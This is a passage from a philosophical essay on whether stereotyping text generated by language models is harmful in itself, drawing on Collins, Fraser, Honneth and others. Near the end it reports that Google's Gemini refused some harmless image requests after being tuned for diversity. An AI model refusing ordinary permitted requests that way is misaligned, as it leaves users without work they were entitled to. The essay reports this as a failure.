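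The argument can't show that text is harmful when it has no effect, as when a story's only reader disbelieves and deletes it. One could reply that the story was dangerous because another reader might have believed it. That danger is a good reason for developers to stop a model from writing such stories, just as police have good reason to stop a driver who runs red lights at empty crossings, but the story did no harm if the driver did none. People who think the deleted story was still wrong need a different argument, perhaps one about the kind of act that demeaning words perform.

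Blodgett and colleagues write that some system behaviours might be harmful "precisely because they maintain social hierarchies". On this explanation, the harm comes from an effect of the behaviours, which doesn't support calling them harmful "in their own right" unless that phrase means only that a system can do harm without itself allocating resources or opportunities.

### Definitions based on hierarchy

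Three of the survey's four authors later co-wrote *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which includes hierarchy in its definition of representational harm. The paper studies image tagging systems, which attach descriptive words to pictures, for instance so that blind users know what a photograph contains. It argues that these systems cause representational harm by helping to reproduce harmful social hierarchies, in which some groups seem inferior and stay in subordinate positions. A system can do this by stereotyping groups, demeaning them, erasing them, or treating their boundaries as natural and fixed. This lowers a group's standing and so harms all its members. By contrast, the paper treats assigning someone a gender without asking as a harm to that individual, though a pattern of such assignments can also lower a group's standing.

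The definition explains how accurate output can be harmful. Some image taggers tend to label pictures of men with professions and pictures of women with words about appearance. Every tag may be correct, but together they suggest that men matter for their work and women for their looks. Similarly, a model could do harm by telling stories about dishonest Black mothers too often, even if each story is realistic.

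Harm is much harder to measure under this definition. Katzman and colleagues describe five families of tests. Researchers can look for tags known to be offensive, compare how often different groups receive a tag, compare error rates, alter a picture to see whether the tags change, or examine the system's internal workings. All five examine the system or its data, and none measures whether people think less of women afterwards. A researcher who reports representational harm based on these tests is therefore assuming the effect on society that the definition requires, which is also the missing premise of the justification argument.

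Developers who try to remove one harm may cause another. They could prevent the stereotype of the dishonest claimant by never showing a Black mother who needs food aid in generated stories, but that would erase the women who do need it. Katzman and colleagues raise the same problem about making a system give every group the same mix of tags, which can deny that belonging to a group affects people's lives.

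Shelby and colleagues extended this definition from image tagging to algorithmic systems in general, in a taxonomy based on 172 articles and frameworks. They also use Collins's term "controlling images", which they define as discourses, images and language that people use to marginalise or oppress a social group. Their examples include image taggers that confuse people with animals. This definition covers any social group, but it doesn't require that the images help justify the oppression. Likening people to animals oppresses them whether or not it gives anyone a reason to think their wages should be low.

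Shelby and colleagues also classify controlling images as demeaning portrayals, but some of Collins's examples fit that category badly. The mammy is portrayed as lovable, and people who praise a strong Black woman usually mean it. A developer who looked for controlling images only in demeaning output would miss a cheerful story about a Black cleaner who is glad to work late for no extra pay.

The idea of hierarchy appears to have spread further than the term. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) cites *Black Feminist Thought*, in which Collins also discusses beauty standards that rank Black women by skin colour and hair. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used the taxonomy from Shelby and colleagues to classify 91 empirical papers. They found representational harm in 62, more than any other kind of harm.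 Of the 91 papers, 55 traced bias to training data and 30 gave no cause. Training data can explain where a model found the dishonest mother, but not why so many people wrote about her. Among 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports for the public, 25 blamed systemic bias, meaning the policies and customs that disadvantage Black people now.

The justification argument also applies to the kind of English a system treats as normal. Blodgett and colleagues use African-American English as their case study. Some systems that detect offensive language rate tweets in this variety as more offensive than other tweets. Many people already regard it as bad English, although it has consistent grammatical rules, and its speakers are penalized for using it at school, in court and when they look for housing. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) argues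 that generated text also gives some varieties more prestige and authority than others. For example, a model could write the food-aid story so that the clerk speaks standard English and only the dishonest mother speaks African-American English. Readers would then see one variety ranked above the other, even though no character mentions language.

### From mass media to language models

By 2000 Collins already counted the internet among the new ways to circulate controlling images, but she assumed that somebody had made them. In her account, elites have the authority to define a society's values, and they use it to exploit old symbols or create new ones. Critics of the 1965 report on Black families could ask what its author, Moynihan, wanted from it. The model, however, puts the lying mother in the story together from patterns in its training text, without anyone at an AI company deciding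 that she will lie.

Nobody designs the stereotypes that a language model generates, which is a problem for Collins's claim that controlling images are "designed" to make injustice look natural. It matters less to the justification argument, which concerns an image's effect on readers. Collins also noticed that these images outlast the conditions that produced them. A model trained on decades of writing could keep an old image in use long after its first users have lost interest in it. People still choose the training text, decide which answers to reward and release the model, so the lack of an ordinary author doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

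A chatbot's story also differs from a television drama in that often only one person ever sees it. Millions of people may watch the drama, and each of them knows that others are watching, so a politician can refer to its characters in a speech and a critic can attack it in a newspaper. A story seen by one person is a poor source of shared excuses for inequality, but it is also hard to criticise, because nobody else knows it exists.

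These private stories may be more alike than they seem. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models imitate interviews with African American speakers. Within each set of imitations, the life stories were so similar that many phrases recurred. If this happens in ordinary use, thousands of people could each get a story with nearly the same mother and assume that the model had invented her for them.

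In the same study, the imitation interviews often described single-parent homes, a childhood on the wrong side of town and doing whatever it took to survive, while the imitation tweets were generally free of such themes. This suggests that one model can look biased or harmless depending on what its user requests, though the comparison is rough because the researchers read only ten interviews and 250 tweets from each set. Some portraits were admiring. In one interview, the speaker's mother worked hard at the post office, "never complained" and always had a hot meal ready, which is close to the superstrong Black mother that Collins distrusted.

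Unlike a television viewer, a user can ask for a different story, such as one in which the mother has a job. This makes an image easier to resist, but it also makes users partly responsible for what they get, as when someone asks for a story about a welfare cheat. The user in the food-aid example asked only for a mother, so the stereotype came from the model's defaults. To support the third premise, an audit should therefore use the vague requests that people actually make, as well as prompts designed to bring out stereotypes.

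The strongest reason to worry about models is probably the amount they write. Suppose that one reader in ten thousand becomes a little more suspicious of people who claim food aid. Nobody would notice so small an effect in a single conversation, but ten million readings would produce a thousand such readers, enough to decide a close county election. That rate is only an assumption, however. The true effect could be zero, and readers who react against the stereotype may cancel out those who absorb it. A generated story may also replace a human one that would have contained the same stereotype. The harm therefore depends on how much more of the stereotype people meet and believe than they would have without the model.

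### What the borrowed sentence leaves out

Blodgett and colleagues keep Collins's claim about what controlling images do, but their sentence leaves out who has the power to define a group, who profits from the definition, how it changes with the economy and how Black women resist it. One sentence could not cover all of that, and elsewhere they draw on other writers to address some of these themes. They ask researchers to start from the experiences of the communities a system affects and to question the power technologists have over those communities.

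One of the examples Blodgett and colleagues use follows Collins's method without mentioning her. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin describes an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, the company's voice assistant. The team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African-American English. The boss answered that Apple products were for the "premium market". Blodgett and colleagues argue that speakers of African-American English are rare in that market because institutions and policies have denied Black Americans the chance to build wealth. The boss treated a result of inequality as a reason to give these speakers less, much as people use the image of the welfare mother to treat a woman's poverty as a reason to cut her benefits.

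Other researchers have reduced Collins's ideas much further. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian et al., 2023) reviewed 30 papers on intersectionality and AI fairness, using six themes from a book by Collins and the sociologist Sirma Bilge. Of these, 97 percent dealt with complexity, which in this field usually means looking at many combinations of groups. Only 53 percent dealt with power, even though a paper had to address just one of several questions about power to count. Some researchers mentioned systems of oppression in their summary and never returned to them. One paper reduced intersectionality to a new variable that combined each person's ethnicity and marital status.

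Ovalle and colleagues don't reject such comparisons, which can be useful. One comparison of the food-aid stories might show that the model portrays unmarried Black mothers as dishonest far more often than married Black mothers or unmarried white ones. A test of race alone or marriage alone could miss that. But the comparison treats all gaps of the same size alike, so it would equally flag a model that portrayed married white bankers as dishonest in sixty stories out of a hundred. Collins would ask what arrangement each stereotype makes acceptable. The stereotype of the dishonest mother makes cutting food aid seem fair, while that of the dishonest banker might, if anything, make people want stricter rules for banks.

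The review also found that 64 percent of the papers that cited work on intersectionality discussed power, compared with 25 percent of the other papers. Reading this work may have drawn researchers' attention to power, or researchers who already cared about power may have been more likely to read it. Ovalle and colleagues add that researchers who discuss power often attribute it to the AI system itself and overlook the people who built the system and decided what it should be good at.

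The justification argument depends on Collins's questions about what a stereotype excuses and who gains from it. Without asking them, a researcher can't explain why the stereotype of the dishonest mother matters more than that of the dull accountant. The argument doesn't depend on much of the rest of her theory. It could still hold if elites didn't invent these images on purpose, or if their history didn't begin with slavery.

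## The case that stereotyping text wrongs people whatever follows from it

Someone who reads a neighbour's diary wrongs her, even if the reader tells nobody, soon forgets it and leaves her no worse off. Perhaps stereotyping text can wrong people in the same way. If so, the story about the Black mother who lies to get food aid wrongs Black mothers even if its only reader disbelieves and deletes it, and the justification argument can't account for that wrong. Other critics of such text agree that harm requires some effect, but they look for it in the feelings or standing of the people portrayed, so they don't need to trace it to anyone's later decisions.

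### What an utterance does

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as promising, ordering or apologising. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who developed the idea, distinguished three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words and their order, the illocution is the request, and the perlocution is whatever results, such as the listener passing the salt.

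Corvi and colleagues apply this scheme to generated text. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutions, and the resulting harm, which they call the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy, as a perlocution.

A stereotyping sentence, in their sense, treats a group's members as like each other and unlike other people, and makes some trait a test of whether someone really belongs, as in "A real Black mother never asks for help". A demeaning sentence sets a group apart in a way that takes power from it, but includes no such test, as in "Mothers on benefits are a disgrace". An erasing sentence ignores differences that matter, as in "Nobody with a job needs food aid".

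Under the scheme's finer categories, praising a group as brave in the face of adversity counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait. The image of the strong Black woman can therefore count as demeaning. Blaming people for their own circumstances counts as erasure because it treats everyone in the hierarchy as equally responsible for what happens. Erasure would include "She shouldn't have had children if she didn't want to be poor" and much of the image of the welfare mother.

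The food-aid story is harder to classify because it contains no sentence about Black mothers in general. The nearest category is caricaturing an individual as a member of a group, but one dishonest character isn't necessarily a caricature. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they classify single outputs rather than patterns across many.

They also hold that entrenchment happens at the moment a model generates the text. The text has to bring a hierarchy to mind and do something more, such as present it as right, give a reason for it or encourage people to act on it. The justification argument is also about giving a reason, but here the reason doesn't have to persuade anyone.

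This makes the harm suspiciously easy to establish. If entrenchment is a real-world effect, like the arrival of the salt, someone has to check that it happened. If it follows automatically from the kind of sentence generated, calling it an effect adds nothing to the classification. The claim also fits badly with their own view that generated text gets its meaning from its readers, since it is then hard to see how a story nobody has opened could have entrenched anything.

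### Whether a model can demean anyone

Many philosophers think a speech act requires a speaker with the right intentions. Ants that happened to trace an insult in the sand wouldn't have insulted anyone. Corvi and colleagues deny that language models have intentions, so they appeal to the reader, who recognises an insult in generated text by the same conventions as in human speech.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, examine the best-studied case, whether chatbots can assert things. In favour of the view that they can, Williams and Bayne point out that being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and that chatbots can defend a statement or withdraw it when a user objects. People also complain about falsehoods in a chatbot's factual answers but not in its fiction, which suggests that they hear only the factual answers as assertions. Against the view, chatbots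 may not understand their words, and may lack beliefs, intentions and any grasp of what the user is thinking.

Losing credibility may also not be bad for language models. According to Williams and Bayne, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility would be bad for that speaker. A thermometer could recalibrate itself after enough complaints, but the complaints aren't bad for it. Williams and Bayne place language models in a category between asserting and not asserting, "proto-assertion". Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, rejects even that, arguing that language models can't understand minds because they can't understand causes. The premise about causes is the weak point, since models now routinely trace software faults to their causes.

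People can criticise the text without settling any of this. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that generated sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no mind. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Readers can see what was wrong with that praise only because "stunning" had its usual meaning. By the same reasoning, a generated sentence that calls Black mothers liars is derogatory whether or not anything meant it.

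Some acts depend on the speaker. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can't really apologise, because an apology requires an agent with capacities that chatbots lack. Demeaning someone seems to depend less on the speaker's state of mind. A "whites only" sign that stays up after the shop's owner has died still demeans the people it excludes.

But if the text wrongs someone, who committed the wrong? The philosopher Philip Nickel compared machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot's conversations usually have no clear equivalent of the father. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the comparison, and concludes that either chatbots don't speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. For stereotypes, a simpler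 answer is that the company can wrong people through carelessness, since it could have tested for such patterns before releasing the model.

### Whether it needs authority

Anyone can insult a group, but ranking it below others seems to require authority, just as only an employer can fire an employee. Langton argues in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015) that speakers can get authority from their hearers. If a quack doctor talks as though he were credible and the crowd goes along with it, he becomes credible, though no more knowledgeable. Speakers can also borrow authority from a custom. A father who tells his sobbing son that "boys don't cry" is giving an order in the form of a report about how boys behave. In a later lecture, *Beyond expression* (2024), Langton held that hate speech can rank a group as inferior and make discrimination against it seem legitimate.

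Langton's examples are all human, but a chatbot could acquire authority in both ways. Suppose a caseworker asks one how to check applications for food aid, and it answers that single mothers often hide a partner's income. If the caseworker trusts the chatbot, its answer has an expert's credibility. The answer also serves as a rule about whom to suspect, though it is worded as a fact. The short story has much less authority, because few people treat fiction as advice.

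McGowan (2022), in *Beyond Speech Acts*, thinks that ordinary speakers with no authority can subordinate people. The central example is a white man who angrily tells an Asian woman in the street that he lost his job because of "your virus" and that she should go back where she belongs. He has no power over her and isn't trying to make a rule. But every contribution to a conversation changes what is appropriate next, usually without anyone intending it. When McGowan mentions a dog called Braun, "the dog" starts to refer to Braun. The same happens in social life generally, where someone who mentions the stain on her own blouse makes it acceptable for others to comment on it. McGowan argues that American society already has norms that disadvantage people who aren't white, and that the man's remark can subordinate this woman because it puts those norms into effect against her.

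This account fits a language model, which has neither rank nor intentions. Once the model has written the mother as a liar, asking for a cleverer lie or a sterner clerk continues the story smoothly, while asking why she has no money seems to change the subject. But this shift in what seems relevant affects only one conversation, and no Black mother need be part of it, whereas the woman in the street was present and could be mistreated. McGowan leaves it to social scientists to establish which norms are in force and what harm they do. Anyone who wanted to conclude that a private story subordinates a group would need the same work done first.

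### Harm to thoughts and feelings

Suppose a bank's software rates a man as a poor credit risk but still approves his loan. The rating may wrongly lead him to think less of himself. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, use this case to argue that most definitions of representational harm are too narrow because they concentrate on observable behaviour, such as insults, discrimination or violence. They define the harm as a change in what people believe, consider or feel about a group, including their own, when that change may hurt somebody. They treat a later hate crime as evidence of this harm rather than the harm itself.

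The harms Chien and Danks list include stress, fear of confirming a stereotype, conflict within or between groups, and a narrower sense of which jobs or hobbies one can pursue. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these. In their main example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of only men, including Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar. A girl who plays might conclude that she has little chance of recognition. To test for such effects, Chien and Danks suggest measures such as a four-question scale of perceived competence and a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. Researchers would have to use them before and after the conversation, and perhaps follow users for years.

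Chien and Danks admit that this is difficult. Constant surveys would irritate users, and a chatbot often doesn't know whether it is talking to a girl who plays soccer. Even if her confidence fell, it would be hard to attribute the fall to one conversation. They expect that researchers will often have to infer changes in thinking from changes in behaviour.

Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, show what such a study might investigate. They analysed 150,000 very short classroom stories written by five models from 2023 or earlier. Characters called Maria were struggling students in about 93 percent of the stories they appeared in, compared with less than a quarter for characters called Sarah. Half the prompts asked for a struggling student, but this doesn't explain why that student was so often Maria. Vassel and colleagues argue from earlier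 psychological research that such stories could weaken Latina students' sense of belonging. They didn't test the stories on students, and only experiments with readers could establish that effect.

Chien and Danks don't think developers can repair the harm just by deleting stereotypes or swapping characters. Making one robber in a story a woman doesn't change the belief that most robbers are men. They would rather have chatbots offer several answers, with reminders that each is only one possibility, and include "counter-narratives" from the perspective of silenced people. A user who asked for the food-aid story might get a second one, in which the mother works nights and her rent takes most of her wages. The order would matter, because people tend to look only at the first few results. Chien and Danks also want companies to measure these harms and withdraw a product if the harms are serious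 enough.

Chien and Danks's definition covers some harms that few people would want to prevent. If a model starts including women in its pictures of computer scientists, some boys may feel less sure that the field is for them. Chien and Danks accept that this could be a representational harm, but argue that boys were never entitled to the advantage that all-male pictures gave them. That seems right, but a questionnaire alone can't establish it, because we also need a view about which feelings of confidence people are owed.

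On this account, the food-aid story harms a woman if it makes her feel ashamed, even if she applies for aid the next day and gets everything she is entitled to. But it doesn't harm her if her thoughts and feelings stay the same.

### Dignity and standing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account of dignity could explain how a portrayal harms a person without changing how she feels. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a person's standing as an equal member of society, rather than her pride or self-esteem. In a decent society, people can shop, travel and send their children to school with the assurance that others will treat them as equals. People who put up racist posters undermine this assurance by warning their targets not to count on it and telling other racists that they are not alone.

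A Black mother applying for food aid should be able to expect the clerk to believe her as readily as any other applicant. If stories about lying Black mothers are everywhere, she may no longer have good reason to expect that, which is a loss to her even if the clerk then treats her fairly. But Waldron made this kind of argument to defend laws against hate speech, and a story about one dishonest mother is far milder than the posters those laws cover.

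Lamarre, on the Blog of the APA, makes the stronger claim that oppressive representations are not "mere shadows" of oppression but help to constitute it, as well as supporting its material harms. Lamarre is replying to people who complained that Quaker Oats's decision to drop the Aunt Jemima name in 2020, during protests over police killings of Black Americans, was a distraction from the real problem. Money, which McGowan uses to explain a related idea, shows how constituting differs from causing. Treating a piece of paper as worth ten dollars doesn't cause it to become money later, because being money consists in people treating it that way. If a group's low standing consists partly in how people portray it, the portrayals are already part of the oppression, whether or not they have further effects. The philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of misrecognition is similar.

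The comparison also suggests that one story doesn't give a group low standing, just as one shopkeeper's refusal doesn't stop a ten-dollar bill from being money. Lamarre's claim is therefore a much better reason to object to thousands of similar stories than to any one of them.

The deleted story shows how these views differ from one another and from the justification argument. Chien and Danks would find no harm in it if its reader's thoughts and feelings didn't change. Waldron's argument gives little reason to object either, because nobody else saw it. Corvi and colleagues could still count it as harmful, but only because they define entrenchment as occurring when the model produces the text. The remaining view is that the story wrongs Black mothers by portraying them as less honest than other people, as reading a diary wrongs its owner. This is the only view on which the wrong doesn't depend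 on any effect, and it is plausible for a model that repeatedly portrays Black mothers as liars. It gives the company a reason to fix the model, but no way to judge how urgent that is compared with fixing faults that cause people to lose food or work.

### Offence and privacy

Critics may object that all this is only offence, which isn't harm. People take offence at satire, blasphemy and accurate news reports, and their anger doesn't prove that anyone has harmed them. Waldron answers that dignity doesn't depend on feelings. A thick-skinned woman can lose her standing among her neighbours without being upset, and a corrupt mayor can be furious about a true report without losing any respect he was owed. This answer is sound, but showing that the woman's standing fell again requires evidence about other people. Chien and Danks can't give the same answer because they do count feelings, but they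 could reply that lasting anxiety, or giving up a sport one loves, is much worse than being offended.

Some critics would add that a stereotype merely expresses an opinion, and that people who dislike it should argue back. McGowan replies that this leaves the arguing to the people being stereotyped, who may not be safe if they answer. They also cannot answer a chatbot's story that they never see.

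Privacy is a more serious problem for the dignity argument. A poster damages public assurance because it is on public display, and a chatbot's story often isn't. Generated text doesn't always stay private, though, which partly answers the objection. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes talking with a chatbot from publishing its output elsewhere, such as on social media. A published story can have the same kind of audience as a poster. Chien and Danks say language models are now so widespread that people meet their output without noticing. Users also know that many others consult the same chatbot. A Black mother who asks for a story about a woman like herself and gets the liar could reasonably suspect that other people are getting the same character.

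That suspicion is weaker than seeing a poster on her own street, so the dignity argument loses some force when text stays private. The argument from thoughts and feelings is just as strong in her case, because she can feel ashamed of the story even if no one else has read it.

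## The case for putting material outcomes first

Suppose a company sells a county software that screens food aid applicants for fraud, and also runs a chatbot that writes stories about mothers who apply for that aid. The company has one engineer free for six months, who could either stop the software from wrongly rating applicants as frauds or stop the chatbot from portraying so many Black mothers as dishonest. Many people would tell her to fix the software first, and they have good reasons. Some would doubt that the stories need fixing at all.

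### Counting losses

Chien and Danks want companies to take portrayals more seriously, but they concede that allocational harms are easier to measure, because they consist of things like lost wages, refused loans and houses that people couldn't buy. Months in prison are just as easy to count. An auditor who compared the county's decisions on families with equal incomes might find that it had wrongly refused 120 of them an average of $400 a month. The company would then know that the problem amounted to $48,000 a month, and the county would know whom to repay. A second audit a year later would show whether the repair had worked. But the engineer who works on the stories could cut the share of Black mothers in them who lie from sixty in a hundred to ten and still not know whether any real mother was better off.

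People also agree more about refusals of aid than about fictional portrayals. Someone who finds complaints about fictional characters oversensitive will usually still accept that families with the same income should get the same aid.

Portrayals are also often easier to change than decisions, so a company could fix its stories, announce that it had dealt with bias and leave its screening software unchanged. Some researchers have made a similar substitution. Blodgett and colleagues found that most papers on language technology that gave allocational harm as a motive studied something else. Chien and Danks see the opposite imbalance in research on algorithms generally, where many fairness tests have concentrated on allocation and representational harm has received less attention.

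However, being easy to count doesn't make a harm more important. A hospital can count broken legs more easily than cases of depression, but it should treat both. Some material losses also go uncounted, such as the aid a mother never applies for because a story has made her ashamed. So these arguments are good reasons to fix the software before the stories when both need the same engineer, but not to leave the stories alone afterward.

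### Fraser on displacement

The philosopher Nancy Fraser made the best-known argument that concern with portrayal can crowd out concern with money. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser (2000) distinguishes claims for redistribution, which seek a fairer division of income and wealth, from claims for recognition, which seek respect for a group. Fraser thought that recognition was displacing redistribution in politics just as economic inequality was growing. Fraser had raised this worry in an earlier essay, *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, pointing to inequalities as basic as how much people eat and how long they live.

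Fraser describes two ways this displacement happens. Some activists treat demeaning portrayals as the root of injustice and overlook the institutions behind them. They may object to people undervaluing "feminine" work without noticing that labour markets turn this into low wages. Others care about poverty but think it results from disrespect, so they expect it to disappear once people respect the poor. Fraser answers that this would be true only in a society without markets, where prestige alone decided who got what. The mother in Collins's account lost her job because a company could make its goods more cheaply overseas, and kinder stories about Black mothers would not have kept the factory open.

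Fraser also worries about reification, which here means treating a group as if it had one fixed identity. Campaigns for a group's "authentic" identity can pressure members to conform to it and discourage criticism within the group, such as criticism of how its men treat its women. The engineer would run this risk if she replaced every dishonest Black mother with a strong, hard-working one. A real mother who was exhausted and short-tempered would then seem a poor example of a Black mother.

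It is hard to say how much the politics of recognition contributed to the decline of redistribution, because Fraser also blames political attacks on equality, the lack of a believable model of socialism, and doubts about whether governments could still manage their economies. The claim about displacement is therefore weaker as history than as a warning. The political theorist Iris Marion Young raised a different objection to Fraser's framework in *Unruly Categories*. She argued that many movements seek recognition as a means to economic and political justice, and that Fraser's abstract categories create the supposed dilemma between the two. For example, people who protest against the image of the welfare mother to stop a cut in benefits are pursuing both aims at once.

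### Misrecognition as unequal status

Fraser's 2000 essay still calls culture "a site of injustice in its own right", which is close to what Blodgett and colleagues later wrote about representational harm. But Fraser defines this injustice, misrecognition, unusually strictly. People suffer it when institutions apply values that prevent them from taking part in social life as equals. A damaged sense of self or other people's low opinion does not count by itself. Fraser's examples include police who associate Black people with crime and welfare policies that stigmatise single mothers as "sexually irresponsible scroungers", a stereotype very like Collins's welfare mother.

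Taking part in society as an equal requires both social standing and money, and having one doesn't guarantee the other. In an example Fraser has used elsewhere, a rich Black banker may be unable to get a taxi to stop for him. A skilled white worker may have full standing but lose his income when a factory shuts. The two kinds of injustice often make each other worse, but Fraser holds that in a capitalist society neither can be fully explained by the other, because markets operate partly by their own rules.

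Fraser's account gives some support to both sides. People who put material outcomes first can cite her warning about displacement and her requirement that misrecognition involve institutions. By that requirement, a private story that its reader deletes is not misrecognition, however demeaning it is. Their opponents can point out that, for Fraser, fair payments are not enough. If the county pays a Black mother everything she is owed but makes her, and no white mother, prove at every visit that no man lives with her, it still does her an injustice.

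Under Fraser's definition, it also matters a great deal where a text ends up. A generated sentence about single mothers hiding their partners' incomes might do no injustice in a short story, but in a county's manual for caseworkers it would help determine how the county treats these women. The remedy would be to change the institution, possibly in one of several ways. Fraser notes that a state could end the unequal treatment of gay couples by letting them marry, or by no longer tying benefits such as health insurance to marriage. The county could likewise train its staff to trust single mothers, or stop asking applicants who lives with them.

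### Honneth's reply

The German philosopher Axel Honneth thought Fraser was wrong to separate redistribution from recognition. They debated this in a joint book, *Redistribution or Recognition?* (Fraser and Honneth, 2003), where Honneth's first reply is titled "Redistribution as Recognition". According to the University of Regina's *Sociology 319* lecture notes, Honneth wanted to understand what motivates people to resist injustice. He thought that underpaid workers and people who face insults both resist because society denies them recognition they think they deserve.

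Honneth argues that capitalist societies justify unequal incomes by achievement, and that what counts as an achievement is a cultural judgment. Looking after one's own children takes skill and long hours, but it usually earns nothing because people don't regard it as a contribution to the economy. A dispute over pay is therefore also a dispute over whose work deserves esteem. By this reasoning, the mother who applies for food aid is already working. If her neighbours saw raising two children as work, they might see her benefits as wages rather than charity.

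Fraser and Honneth disagree partly because they use "recognition" differently. *Participatory parity and self-realisation* explains that Fraser restricts the word to equal status, while Honneth uses it much more generally. But they also disagree about causes. Fraser's rejoinder argues against reducing capitalist society to its "recognition order". The factory illustrates her point, because its owners could have admired their workers and still moved it to where wages were lower. Honneth better explains why childcare is unpaid and why the mother feels insulted as well as poor.

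If Honneth is right, ranking allocation above representation makes little sense, because beliefs about who deserves what shape how a society distributes money. That would make portrayals more important in general, but it wouldn't show that a chatbot's portrayals influence those beliefs much.

### When the generalisation is true

Other critics doubt that stereotyping text is wrong at all, and some point out that stereotypes can be accurate. The social psychologist Lee Jussim has argued this for many years, notably in *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012). Researchers usually test accuracy by asking people what share of a group has some trait and comparing their answers with a census or survey. In a 1978 study by Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt, Americans estimated what share of Black Americans, and of Americans overall, had finished high school, were unemployed or received welfare.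 Their estimates were often fairly close to official figures, and where they were wrong they tended to understate the difference between the groups. Jussim finds that beliefs about race and gender in the United States are commonly accurate in this sense, but beliefs about national character are accurate much less often.

Suppressing a true association can also do harm. Chien and Danks observe that people with less education may currently be worse credit risks. A lender that hid this might approve loans without giving the borrowers the support they need to repay them, and a government trying to widen access to credit would lose useful information.

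But a true average can mislead people about its causes. In a hypothetical town with 150 Black mothers and 850 white mothers, a factory closes, and 45 of the Black mothers and 85 of the white mothers lose their jobs. Those 130 mothers apply for food aid, and no other mothers do.

| | Black mothers | White mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 150 | 850 |
| Worked at the factory | 45 | 85 |
| Apply for food aid | 45 | 85 |
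| Share who apply | 30% | 10% |

Black mothers in this town are three times as likely to apply, but the whole difference comes from where the women worked. Every mother who worked at the factory applies, whatever her race, and none of the others do. If better employers had refused to hire Black women, discrimination would explain why so many of them were at the factory. Someone who knew only the difference in application rates might suppose instead that Black mothers cared less about working. The image of the welfare mother replaces the explanation about jobs with this one about character, and it can do so without misstating any figures. Du Bois and Moynihan likewise drew opposite conclusions from similar facts about Black families.

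The same figures don't justify a chatbot making its applicant Black by default. Most applicants are white, and only 45 out of 130, or about 35 percent, are Black. That share is different from the chance that a Black mother applies, which is 30 percent.

The accuracy argument also tends to support a milder claim than the one in the text. Evidence that people can estimate how many Black mothers receive welfare doesn't show whether these mothers lie to get it. Jussim adds that people usually rely less on a stereotype once they know something about the individual. A caseworker who has this woman's pay slips has little need for a group average.

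### Characters that a story needs

Writers need stereotypes for many legitimate purposes. A novel about Washington in 1965 may need an official who believes that Black mothers ruin their sons, and a satire on welfare politics may need a politician who invents a welfare cheat to win votes. Pecola Breedlove's mother in *The Bluest Eye* closely resembles the mammy stereotype, but Toni Morrison shows how her devotion to a white family harms her daughter. A filter that removed every character resembling a stereotype would have spoiled the novel.

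This is a strong argument against banning stereotyped characters, though few critics of language models would want such a ban. It is a poor defence of the food-aid story, because nothing in the request called for a liar. It also depends on the stereotype serving a purpose in the story. Morrison's readers learn where the mother's devotion comes from and whom it hurts, while the clerk's last line only confirms that she was right to be suspicious.

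A related argument is that users, rather than the company, should be responsible for what they get because they choose what to ask for. This seems right when a user asks for a character who cheats on welfare, but the company is still responsible for details the user leaves open, because its training determines how the model fills them in.

### The Gemini images

Google's attempt to control such details in pictures went wrong in February 2024. It had just added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that used the Imagen 2 model to generate images of people. Users found that it put people of various ethnicities into scenes where they didn't belong. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to make images of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from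 generating images of people.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model became far too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

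Critics of such corrections can fairly say that Google falsified history to avoid a stereotype. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier can also hide who the Nazis were and whom they persecuted. But varying the people in pictures of dog walkers falsifies nothing, because the request doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Google mistakenly applied the same rule to both kinds of request.

It is harder to decide which mix of people a model should show when the request doesn't specify one. In the imagined town, a company could make 35 of every 100 fictional applicants Black, to match the real applicants, or 50, to treat the groups alike. Matching the facts avoids hiding who is poor. But even with accurate numbers, readers could misunderstand why Black mothers were applying more often if none of the stories mentioned the factory.

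Many people who complained about Gemini's images evidently thought that a portrayal could be objectionable in itself. They were not putting material outcomes first, since nobody lost a job or a benefit because Gemini depicted a Viking as Black. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, nevertheless told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

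### The order on "woke AI"

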